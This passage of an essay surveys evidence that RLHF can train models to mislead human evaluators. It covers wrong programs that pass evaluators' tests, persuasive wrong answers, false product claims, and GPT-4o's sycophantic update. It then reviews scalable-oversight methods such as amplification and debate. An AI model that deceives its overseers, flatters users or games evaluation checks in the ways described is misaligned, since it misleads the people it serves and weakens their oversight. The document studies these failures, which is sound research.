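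Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with programs. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the evaluators had written these tests later and the model had never seen them. In one example, the program from after RLHF passed the evaluator's tests and the earlier one did not, although the later program passed only 26.8 percent of the problem's full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3 percent.

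Wrong programs also became harder to read, with more nested loops and fewer separate, named functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on trying inputs, the check these programs were best at passing. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

All of these changes removed a cue that evaluators use when they can't check everything. Appearance also affects judgments in ordinary RLHF data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators are strongly biased towards responses with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Part of this may be a real preference, since a clear layout helps readers, but a model can just as easily add bold text to a wrong answer.

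Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. An existing method almost perfectly recognised bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it was hardly better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### What the training rewarded

Critics have disputed the paper's claim that its training is standard practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the code because they wanted to build on the experiment. Their trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

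Chandna and colleagues found two reasons why it might do this. The reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't tell which answer was right and could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model in training saw only the start of the passage, because the code cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86 to 89 percent of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model in this position can't learn to be right more often, though it can learn to argue well for a guess.

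They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model of about the same size that could take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50 percent.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model being trained. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage made a very large difference. But in their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, and that didn't happen here. They conclude that the original effect was fragile. That seems right, but it contradicts their own summary, which attributes the effect entirely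 to the missing text. The result also doesn't show that the model with the shortened passages was harmless. If its reward went up while its accuracy stayed near chance, it may well have become more persuasive. Only a new experiment with people could settle that, and they didn't rerun the human study.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged denser and less readable programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. The reward in this experiment was also flawed, but deliberately, in a way that copied how people in the pilot had tested programs.

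In a reply published with the critique on a forum, Wen and colleagues say that they intended the flaws in the reward but not the deception of people. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long text, and they note that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The explanation about hurried evaluators would be more convincing if their paper had mentioned it. Even a hurried evaluator can look up one quotation, which this reward model couldn't do. A reader who commented on an earlier posting of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, observed that later papers had cited the experiment as a natural example of the problem.

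The question task is now weak evidence on whether normal RLHF produces misleading models, which is the subject of the dispute. The dispute has much less bearing on whether people can recognise wrong outputs that look right. Regardless of how the model came to write those arguments, 35 people with a financial incentive read them and accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

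### Claims about facts that only the model can see

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that earlier research had trained with RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction. In the main experiment, the model acts as a shopping assistant for a user who sees only prices and asks for a product with some feature, such as 5G. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way.

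For the 8-billion-parameter model, they report how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model internally represented as true, using the probabilities it gave to the answers of a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. The researchers infer that the model still represented the facts about the products, but its claims had mostly stopped reflecting them.

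This experiment used another language model to classify the claims, and did not measure whether shoppers believed them. Like the people watching the robot hand, the user couldn't see the relevant facts, so she couldn't have caught a false claim by thinking harder. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction can produce false statements, but it provides little evidence about how well people judge what they can see.

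The same paper provides some evidence on that ability, though. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people labelled responses for empty rhetoric, vague wording, misleading half-truths and unsupported claims. They hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If a developer asked similar people to mark misleading responses, the labels would depend heavily on who gave them.

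### Do raters have a preference to report?

Low agreement could mean that people have different standards or that they have no settled opinion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for the second possibility with a choice blindness experiment, a method from psychology. In the original version, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. The participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time.

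Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI responses. They picked the better response in each pair and, for half of the pairs, explained their choice on the next page, which normally showed only the response they had picked. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported no swaps at all.

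One participant chose a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be linked with the name Lucifer. The next page showed the response they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised the rejected response as specific and accurate.

That case is striking but not typical. Wu sorted the explanations by which response they described.

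| Content of the explanation | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the displayed response is the wrong one | 9% |
| Describes the response the person had really picked | 34.5% |
| Describes the substituted response | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

People clearly defended a response they had rejected in only about a fifth of cases. They more often gave reasons that fitted their real choice, which suggests that some remembered it and either didn't look closely at the new page or took the swap for a technical fault. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick when a final questionnaire asked about it. Language models sorted the reasons, with some human checking, so the exact shares are uncertain.

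Choice blindness experiments test whether people remember and monitor their choices. Someone could fully understand both responses, choose the better one for a good reason, and still miss the swap a moment later. The 91 percent figure also doesn't measure errors in RLHF data, because on a real platform the label is the person's first click, and nobody swaps it.

The response pairs in the experiment came from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1 percent of the time. If one response in every pair were better, and every evaluator independently picked it with the same probability q, two evaluators would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 56.1 percent would then imply a q of about 0.67, so each person would choose the worse response about one time in three. Differences in taste could produce the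 same figure, as could many pairs in which the two responses were equally good.

### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

Wu then measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping a random share of the labels in the same dataset and training reward models on the result. For one model, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong, while for a larger model it halved at 33 percent. But the share of pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent. A developer who watched only this share might not notice the problem.

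The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. Take the earlier example, in which evaluators prefer response A to response B 88 percent of the time. If someone swaps a share s of the labels at random, A's share becomes

0.88 × (1 − s) + 0.12 × s.

| Labels swapped | A's share | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

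The stability of the ranking is partly good news, because A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Wu also let the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. With half the labels swapped, the model's choice was no better than random, though its score for the chosen response kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Both results are to be expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two, whatever the scores mean.

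The result for errors that aren't random is more worrying. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller model reversed 40 percent of its preferences. Swapping the same number on the easiest pairs reversed 23 percent. Evaluators who struggle are most likely to go wrong on close pairs, but if they guess, they get half of these right, whereas Wu made all of these labels wrong. Real evaluators would have to be misled, as they were in the study by Wen and colleagues, and not just unsure, to do this much damage.

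### Ratings that change with the wording

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who hold no opinion. The term goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF data contain many such answers. Their clearest case is the person who gave the same greeting three very different scores.

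Their broader measure uses pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. In PRISM, 20 percent of these pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms 36 percent did. They also report that the median PRISM rater contradicted herself on 56 percent of her pairs. That is hard to reconcile with 20 percent overall unless people with few pairs were much less consistent than people with many, so the 20 percent figure is safer to rely on.

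Contradictory ratings of generic content, such as greetings, all looked like non-attitudes. But when the content was contested, people seemed to weigh real considerations differently on different days. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 on different occasions to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could reasonably seem balanced or evasive.

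In the most extreme contradiction, a rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power output by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a constructed preference that followed the surface wording. A simpler explanation is that the rater may not have known what boron does in a reactor and took the second request for a question about generating more electricity. Someone can have a stable preference against reactor accidents and still not recognise that a plan like this could cause one.

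If so, some of the instability in these data comes from raters misunderstanding the prompts. The data can't show how much, because nobody asked the raters what they thought the prompts meant. The evidence on wording is also limited to seven pairs of prompts, only three of which were meant to be equivalent. On those three, 17 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Carelessness could also explain the contradictions, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that they persist among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen these people out in advance. Removing them afterwards reversed nearly a fifth of the majority harm verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them leads to a better reward model.

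### Costly to check or impossible to understand

An evaluator can miss a mistake in an output because she doesn't have enough time to check it, or because she doesn't understand the output well enough to recognise the mistake however long she looks. Which reason applies depends on the person, since a programmer might be unable to recognise a flaw in a proof that is obvious to a mathematician. With advanced AI, the fear is that nobody will understand some outputs well enough to judge them.

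Wen and colleagues tested only outputs that are time-consuming to check. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions and written the tests for the programs, so people can evidently do both tasks. The researchers didn't confirm that their own 45 evaluators would have succeeded with more time, but this seems likely for a passage that takes 15 minutes to read. With the robot hand and the shopping assistant, the obstacle was instead hidden facts, which a better camera or a list of product features would have revealed.

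The short time limits make the experiment less relevant to careful evaluation, but no less relevant to RLHF as some developers practise it. Wen and colleagues note that much crowdsourced feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on each judgment. Evaluators also judged one output at a time, while RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Seeing a correct and an incorrect program side by side might have helped them, or they might have chosen the incorrect one because it passed the same few tests.

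A stronger model can probably write more convincing wrong answers, but it also needs to write fewer of them, because being right is often the easiest way to win approval. Suppose half of a weak model's outputs are wrong and evaluators accept 30 percent of those. Then 15 percent of all its outputs are errors that evaluators accept. If a stronger model is wrong only 10 percent of the time but evaluators accept 60 percent of its errors, that figure falls to 6 percent, even though the false positive rate has doubled. So the rise in the false positive rate shows that people would be less able to find a stronger model's remaining errors, but it doesn't by itself show that they would be worse off with that model.

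When outputs are slow but possible to check, a developer can measure how often evaluators are wrong. Suppose a thorough check of a program takes three hours. He doesn't have time to check 10,000 programs, but he can check a random 100 of those that evaluators approved. If 30 of them are faulty, he knows that somewhere between 20 and 40 percent of all approvals are mistakes, and he can change the training before relying on it. If no one can understand the programs, no one can do the check, and he can't tell whether 5 percent or 70 percent of approvals are mistakes.

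Experimenters who want to study such outputs face the same difficulty, because they can't score people's verdicts without knowing the right answers. They could use substitutes. Laypeople could judge work that specialists have already marked, or mathematicians could judge a proof that is too long for them to follow but that a computer has verified. Researchers who study debate between AI systems have used judges who aren't allowed to read the passage in question. These methods all make the output hard for the judge to evaluate, but each relies on some other person or machine that can tell whether the output is right.

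It isn't obvious how evaluators would behave without that. In the programming task, the extra wrong approvals after RLHF came mostly from students who said they were 75 percent confident, not 100. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of errors. People who face a plan they can't understand at all might be even more cautious and refuse to approve it. Or they might run the few checks they can think of and accept whatever passes, as the students did when the code became unreadable.

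## Evidence from AI systems in use

Wen and colleagues knew which of their models' outputs were wrong, but usually nobody knows this about an AI system that a company has released. The company also tends to change several things at once and decides what to publish about them. A case from ordinary use can therefore show that a failure happens to real users, but not how common it is, and it rarely isolates the cause.

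Useful cases come from a popular chatbot, research mathematics, and research and programming that people have largely handed over to AI. They bear on three of the four abilities that an answer depends on: understanding a description, foreseeing what an option will cause, and foreseeing how one will value the result. They do not bear on the fourth, weighing stated probabilities, because nobody in these cases had to do so.

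### A chatbot that told users what they wanted to hear

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

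Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 3 points lower on the thumbs data. If the thumbs data make up a fifth of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by half a point.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their side-by-side choices between replies, and how much they used it. But this was a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained partly on users' ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training will produce more of it, and the model will then score better on the test.

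Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent a lot of time talking to the model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of the company's standard pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the good evaluation results than to the testers' vague unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

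The users presumably understood the replies they were rating. But a thumbs-up records a user's reaction as she reads a reply, and the restaurant she is planning may not fail until next year. She also sees only her own conversation. Praise for her plan is informative only if the model would have criticised a bad plan, and she can't find that out without seeing what it tells other people. The users failed to foresee what a reply would cause, and partial observability made this harder.

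Users may have wanted the flattery they got. OpenAI judged the update against its own written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and neither account includes a follow-up with the people who had liked it. Still, it is hard to believe that encouraging impulsive decisions served them well. After two days of full release, early usage and feedback had also convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, so people could evidently recognise the problem once they had seen enough of the model's behaviour. Hui and Boutilier's toolbar experiment likewise suggested that a brief trial can be a bad guide to what people think after longer use.

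The evidence on the cause is weaker. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal.

### Letting a computer check the proof

In mathematics, developers can sometimes avoid asking people which output is better. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Many came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

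A developer who has such a checker can count a proof as good if Lean accepts it, so being persuasive doesn't help a wrong argument pass. If the proof leaves no steps unfinished and adds no assumptions of its own, Lean's acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms.

Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator writes "the sum of two positive whole numbers" instead, Lean will accept a trivial proof that leaves the conjecture unresolved. Real mistranslations are harder to spot. But checking a statement and the definitions it uses is usually much less work than checking a long proof, so using Lean greatly reduces what people have to judge.

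The paper that people read can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

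Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, announced in September. In one place, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse that step can't rely on the Lean check. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

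A faithful translation would have to resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do this. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not establish how often translation fails in ordinary papers.

### The results without a machine-checked proof

Only about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

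OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing OpenAI, attributes the discovery of the problems to an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Nobody had checked all the other papers, so three out of 722 can't be taken as an error rate.

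Experts who looked at the manuscripts gave mixed reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. So some specialists could not understand the argument they were supposed to judge, and where there was no Lean proof, they had nothing else to rely on.

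OpenAI handled a later result differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, decide what to do with it. Withholding the proof may prevent another hasty withdrawal, but it also stops others from checking it for mistakes.

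A proof checker can't assess whether a result matters, but mathematicians often can, even without following the proof. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant; only one had a Lean proof.

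These mathematicians could foresee the value of a result, if true, when they couldn't yet tell whether it was true, because a theorem has an exact statement that people can understand separately from its proof. The managers choosing between 200-page plans for their hospital have no such statement. A computer might be able to prove that the code never deletes an allergy record, if someone thought of stating that requirement, but nobody could write down a formal statement of everything that would make the plan good for the hospital.

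### Researchers who could still judge

People can still judge some of what advanced AI systems produce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as though for the conference.

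Both rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that the agent's main examples appeared hand-picked. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not measure whether these verdicts were correct. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But other people can check the objections, and many of them had already appeared in the agents' own automated reviews. No draft passed those reviews, though, so a good paper might have failed too.

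The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and reviews this thorough take days. Ordinary conference reviewers have less time and often less expertise. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. The agents' first drafts were also so hard to follow that the researchers told them to rewrite the papers more accessibly. Even after the rewrite, Africa found the writing dense enough to obscure what the agent had done.

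With that help, both reviewers understood enough to see that the papers wouldn't advance the field. They could therefore understand the output and foresee what it would lead to. This is a counterexample to the idea that experts can no longer evaluate frontier AI systems, but the case was fairly easy because both papers had obvious weaknesses. It doesn't show that the same reviewers would have noticed one subtle mistake in an otherwise excellent paper.

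### More code than people review

Reviewers at most companies can't spend days on each piece of work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally become part of the product only after colleagues review them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

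By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Not all of the increase was due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. By the end of the period, about 90 percent of pull requests involved AI, according to the company's own labels.

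The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because there were more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives roughly the following figures:

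| What human reviewers did | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | In the same proportion, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers made up for much of the missing human review, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The trend may not be the same everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor.

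At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and even declined slightly. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that human review still worked. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the measure misses undiscovered faults and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The rate could have stayed flat because the AI-written code was good, because the automated reviewers caught the mistakes, or because people noticed fewer of them.

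These data don't suggest that the programmers became worse at understanding code or predicting what it would do. Each had about twice as many pull requests and used those abilities on a smaller share of them. An approval without a comment might follow a careful reading or a glance, so the study can't show how much of the code people understood when they approved it.

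## Scalable oversight: methods for strengthening the evaluator

Asking the hospital's managers better questions won't help them predict how much downtime a 200-page plan for their new records software will cause, so researchers looked for ways to improve the evaluator.

The need for stronger evaluators will probably grow. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* points out that progress in AI lets systems take on harder tasks but doesn't enable people to reliably evaluate harder ones. It proposes using AI to help people evaluate.

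### Two meanings of the term

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used "scalable oversight" for the problem of training an AI system when a thorough evaluation takes too long to repeat for every attempt. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would still please her after a few hours of close inspection, but she can't spend hours on every training attempt. Developers therefore rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug.

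Their main proposal was to let the robot learn from all its attempts while the owner inspects only a few, perhaps one in ten. In one version, a form of query design, the robot picks the attempts it would learn most from having judged. This suits the example because anyone can judge an office in an afternoon. In the same year, Taylor et al. (2016) asked how to train systems whose actions capable overseers can assess more easily, which changes the output instead of the evaluator.

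Two years later, the concern had shifted to tasks that one person can neither perform nor follow well enough to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described such tasks as "beyond human scale" and gave the examples of setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) then defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost and the difficulty of evaluation as motives. Some recent papers, including *The Oversight Game* (2025), attribute the later meaning to the 2016 paper.

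More hours or better spot checks help an evaluator who is short of time, but not one who wouldn't understand the plan even after a year. Lack of time, the older problem, also remains. The programmers He and colleagues studied could presumably read the code, but there was too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature on extending human oversight to such volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using the newer methods in production.

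### Splitting the plan into smaller questions

Christiano and his co-authors call their method iterated amplification. They illustrate it with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, but it works the same way for the hospital:

1. A manager has to decide whether to accept the plan. She starts with a smaller question, such as how long the wards will be without records.
2. A copy of the current model answers. She asks more questions, which can depend on the earlier answers, and then gives her verdict.
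3. Developers train the model to predict her verdict from the original question alone.
4. They repeat the process, with the improved model as her assistant.

At first the model answers at random, so the manager can answer only the questions she could answer alone. Suppose these are questions about a single page. Once the model has learned to answer them, she can answer a question about six pages by splitting it into six one-page questions. The model then learns to answer six-page questions, and the next two rounds take it to 36 pages and then 216, which is more than the plan contains. She never has to read the whole plan, because she looks only at the passages a question requires. To save her time, developers also train a second model to imitate how she picks questions and combines answers.

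Of the four abilities that a sound answer requires, amplification mainly helps the evaluator with understanding the description. It helps her foresee consequences only if somebody thinks to ask about them. She must still judge how much each consequence matters, because she has to weigh cost against risk when she combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these value judgments from her along with the facts.

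The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. Even a 10 percent advantage gives the model something to learn from. Human organisations often outperform individuals, which lends the assumption some support. In tests on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, the model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems, so the tests don't show whether people can split up a real plan.

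Some faults can't be found by checking each part separately. Suppose page 12 gives every undated record a default date of 1900, and page 170 deletes everything older than 1950. Neither page looks wrong on its own, but together they delete every undated record. To find the fault, somebody has to ask how the two pages interact, and a manager who doesn't know that undated records exist has no reason to ask.

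### Training assistants on easier evaluations

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose a related method called recursive reward modelling. It begins with a reward model learned from people's judgments, as in RLHF. The method is recursive because systems trained this way on easy tasks then help people judge harder ones.

For the hospital, developers might first train an assistant to trace what a short piece of code does to one patient's record. Staff can judge its work by running the code on a test record. They can then use this assistant to help them judge a second one, which reports every way a whole module might lose data. Staff can use both assistants to judge complete plans, and those judgments can be used to train the system that writes the plans.

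Leike and his co-authors describe their proposal as a form of iterated amplification in which the person and her helpers only have to judge what the system produces. The system can therefore find plans that none of them would have thought of. In the version that Christiano and his co-authors tested, the model instead learns to imitate the answer that the person and her helpers produce.

This method mainly helps evaluators foresee what an option will cause, because the assistants can run tests, search for side effects and summarise what they find. It assumes that each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. It also requires the evaluation to be complete. If nobody checks what happens to allergy records, the planning system may treat them however best improves its score elsewhere.

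Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions. This may be harder than it sounds. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a solution that somebody presents from writing out everything that would count as acceptable. Writing out such a list is itself a kind of production, so the usual claim that judging is easier than producing doesn't apply to it.

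Mistakes may also build up from one level to the next. Suppose a model answers questions about one page correctly 98 percent of the time, and one wrong answer out of six makes the combined answer wrong. The middle column below shows how often the combined answer is right if mistakes on different questions are independent. The last column assumes that three models answer each subquestion, that their mistakes are also independent, and that their majority answer is used.

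| Pages covered by the question | One answer to each subquestion | Majority of three independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 89% | 99.3% |
| 36 | 48% | 99.9% |
| 216 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Leike and his co-authors leave open whether errors will grow or shrink, and suggest having groups of models vote as one way to reduce them. The table shows why this could work very well. But three copies of one model will often make the same mistake, in which case voting adds little.

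### Letting two models argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two copies of a model read the whole plan and give their verdicts. The copies, each trained to win, then take turns making short statements, and the manager picks the winner by deciding which has given the most true and useful information.

Suppose one copy, the critic, recommends rejecting the plan because a script on page 143 deletes allergy records that have no date. The copy defending the plan replies that an earlier script fills in missing dates. The critic answers that the earlier script does so only for patients admitted after 2010, and shows the line that sets this limit. The manager can check that line without reading the rest of the plan.

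A full assessment would cover every argument and every reply to it, which is far more than a human judge can review. But if both debaters choose their strongest points, a single line of argument is evidence about all the rest, much as an amateur can infer from one game between two professionals who is probably the better player. This works only if a debater who abandons a refuted claim for a new one loses.

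Irving and his co-authors use an example about counting prime numbers to show how this can settle very large questions. The same approach applies to the hospital. Suppose the defender claims that all of the hospital's million records will arrive intact, and the critic disagrees. The defender must make the same claim about each half of the records, and the critic says which half contains a loss. They divide that half again, and after 20 rounds they reach a single record, which the manager can look up. If the original claim was false and the critic always picked a half that contained a loss, the defender made a false claim at every stage.

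The paper also proves a general version. If the judge is a program that can make only quick checks, perfectly played debates can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which develops related protocols, still assumes that the judge has a description of the computation but lacks the power to carry it out. It leaves open the case in which we don't know how to do the task at all.

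Debate lets the manager understand the description and foresee the consequences, but only on the point in dispute. Its advantage over amplification is that the manager doesn't have to think of the right question. The critic has a reason to find the problem with pages 12 and 170, and the manager only has to recognise it when she sees it.

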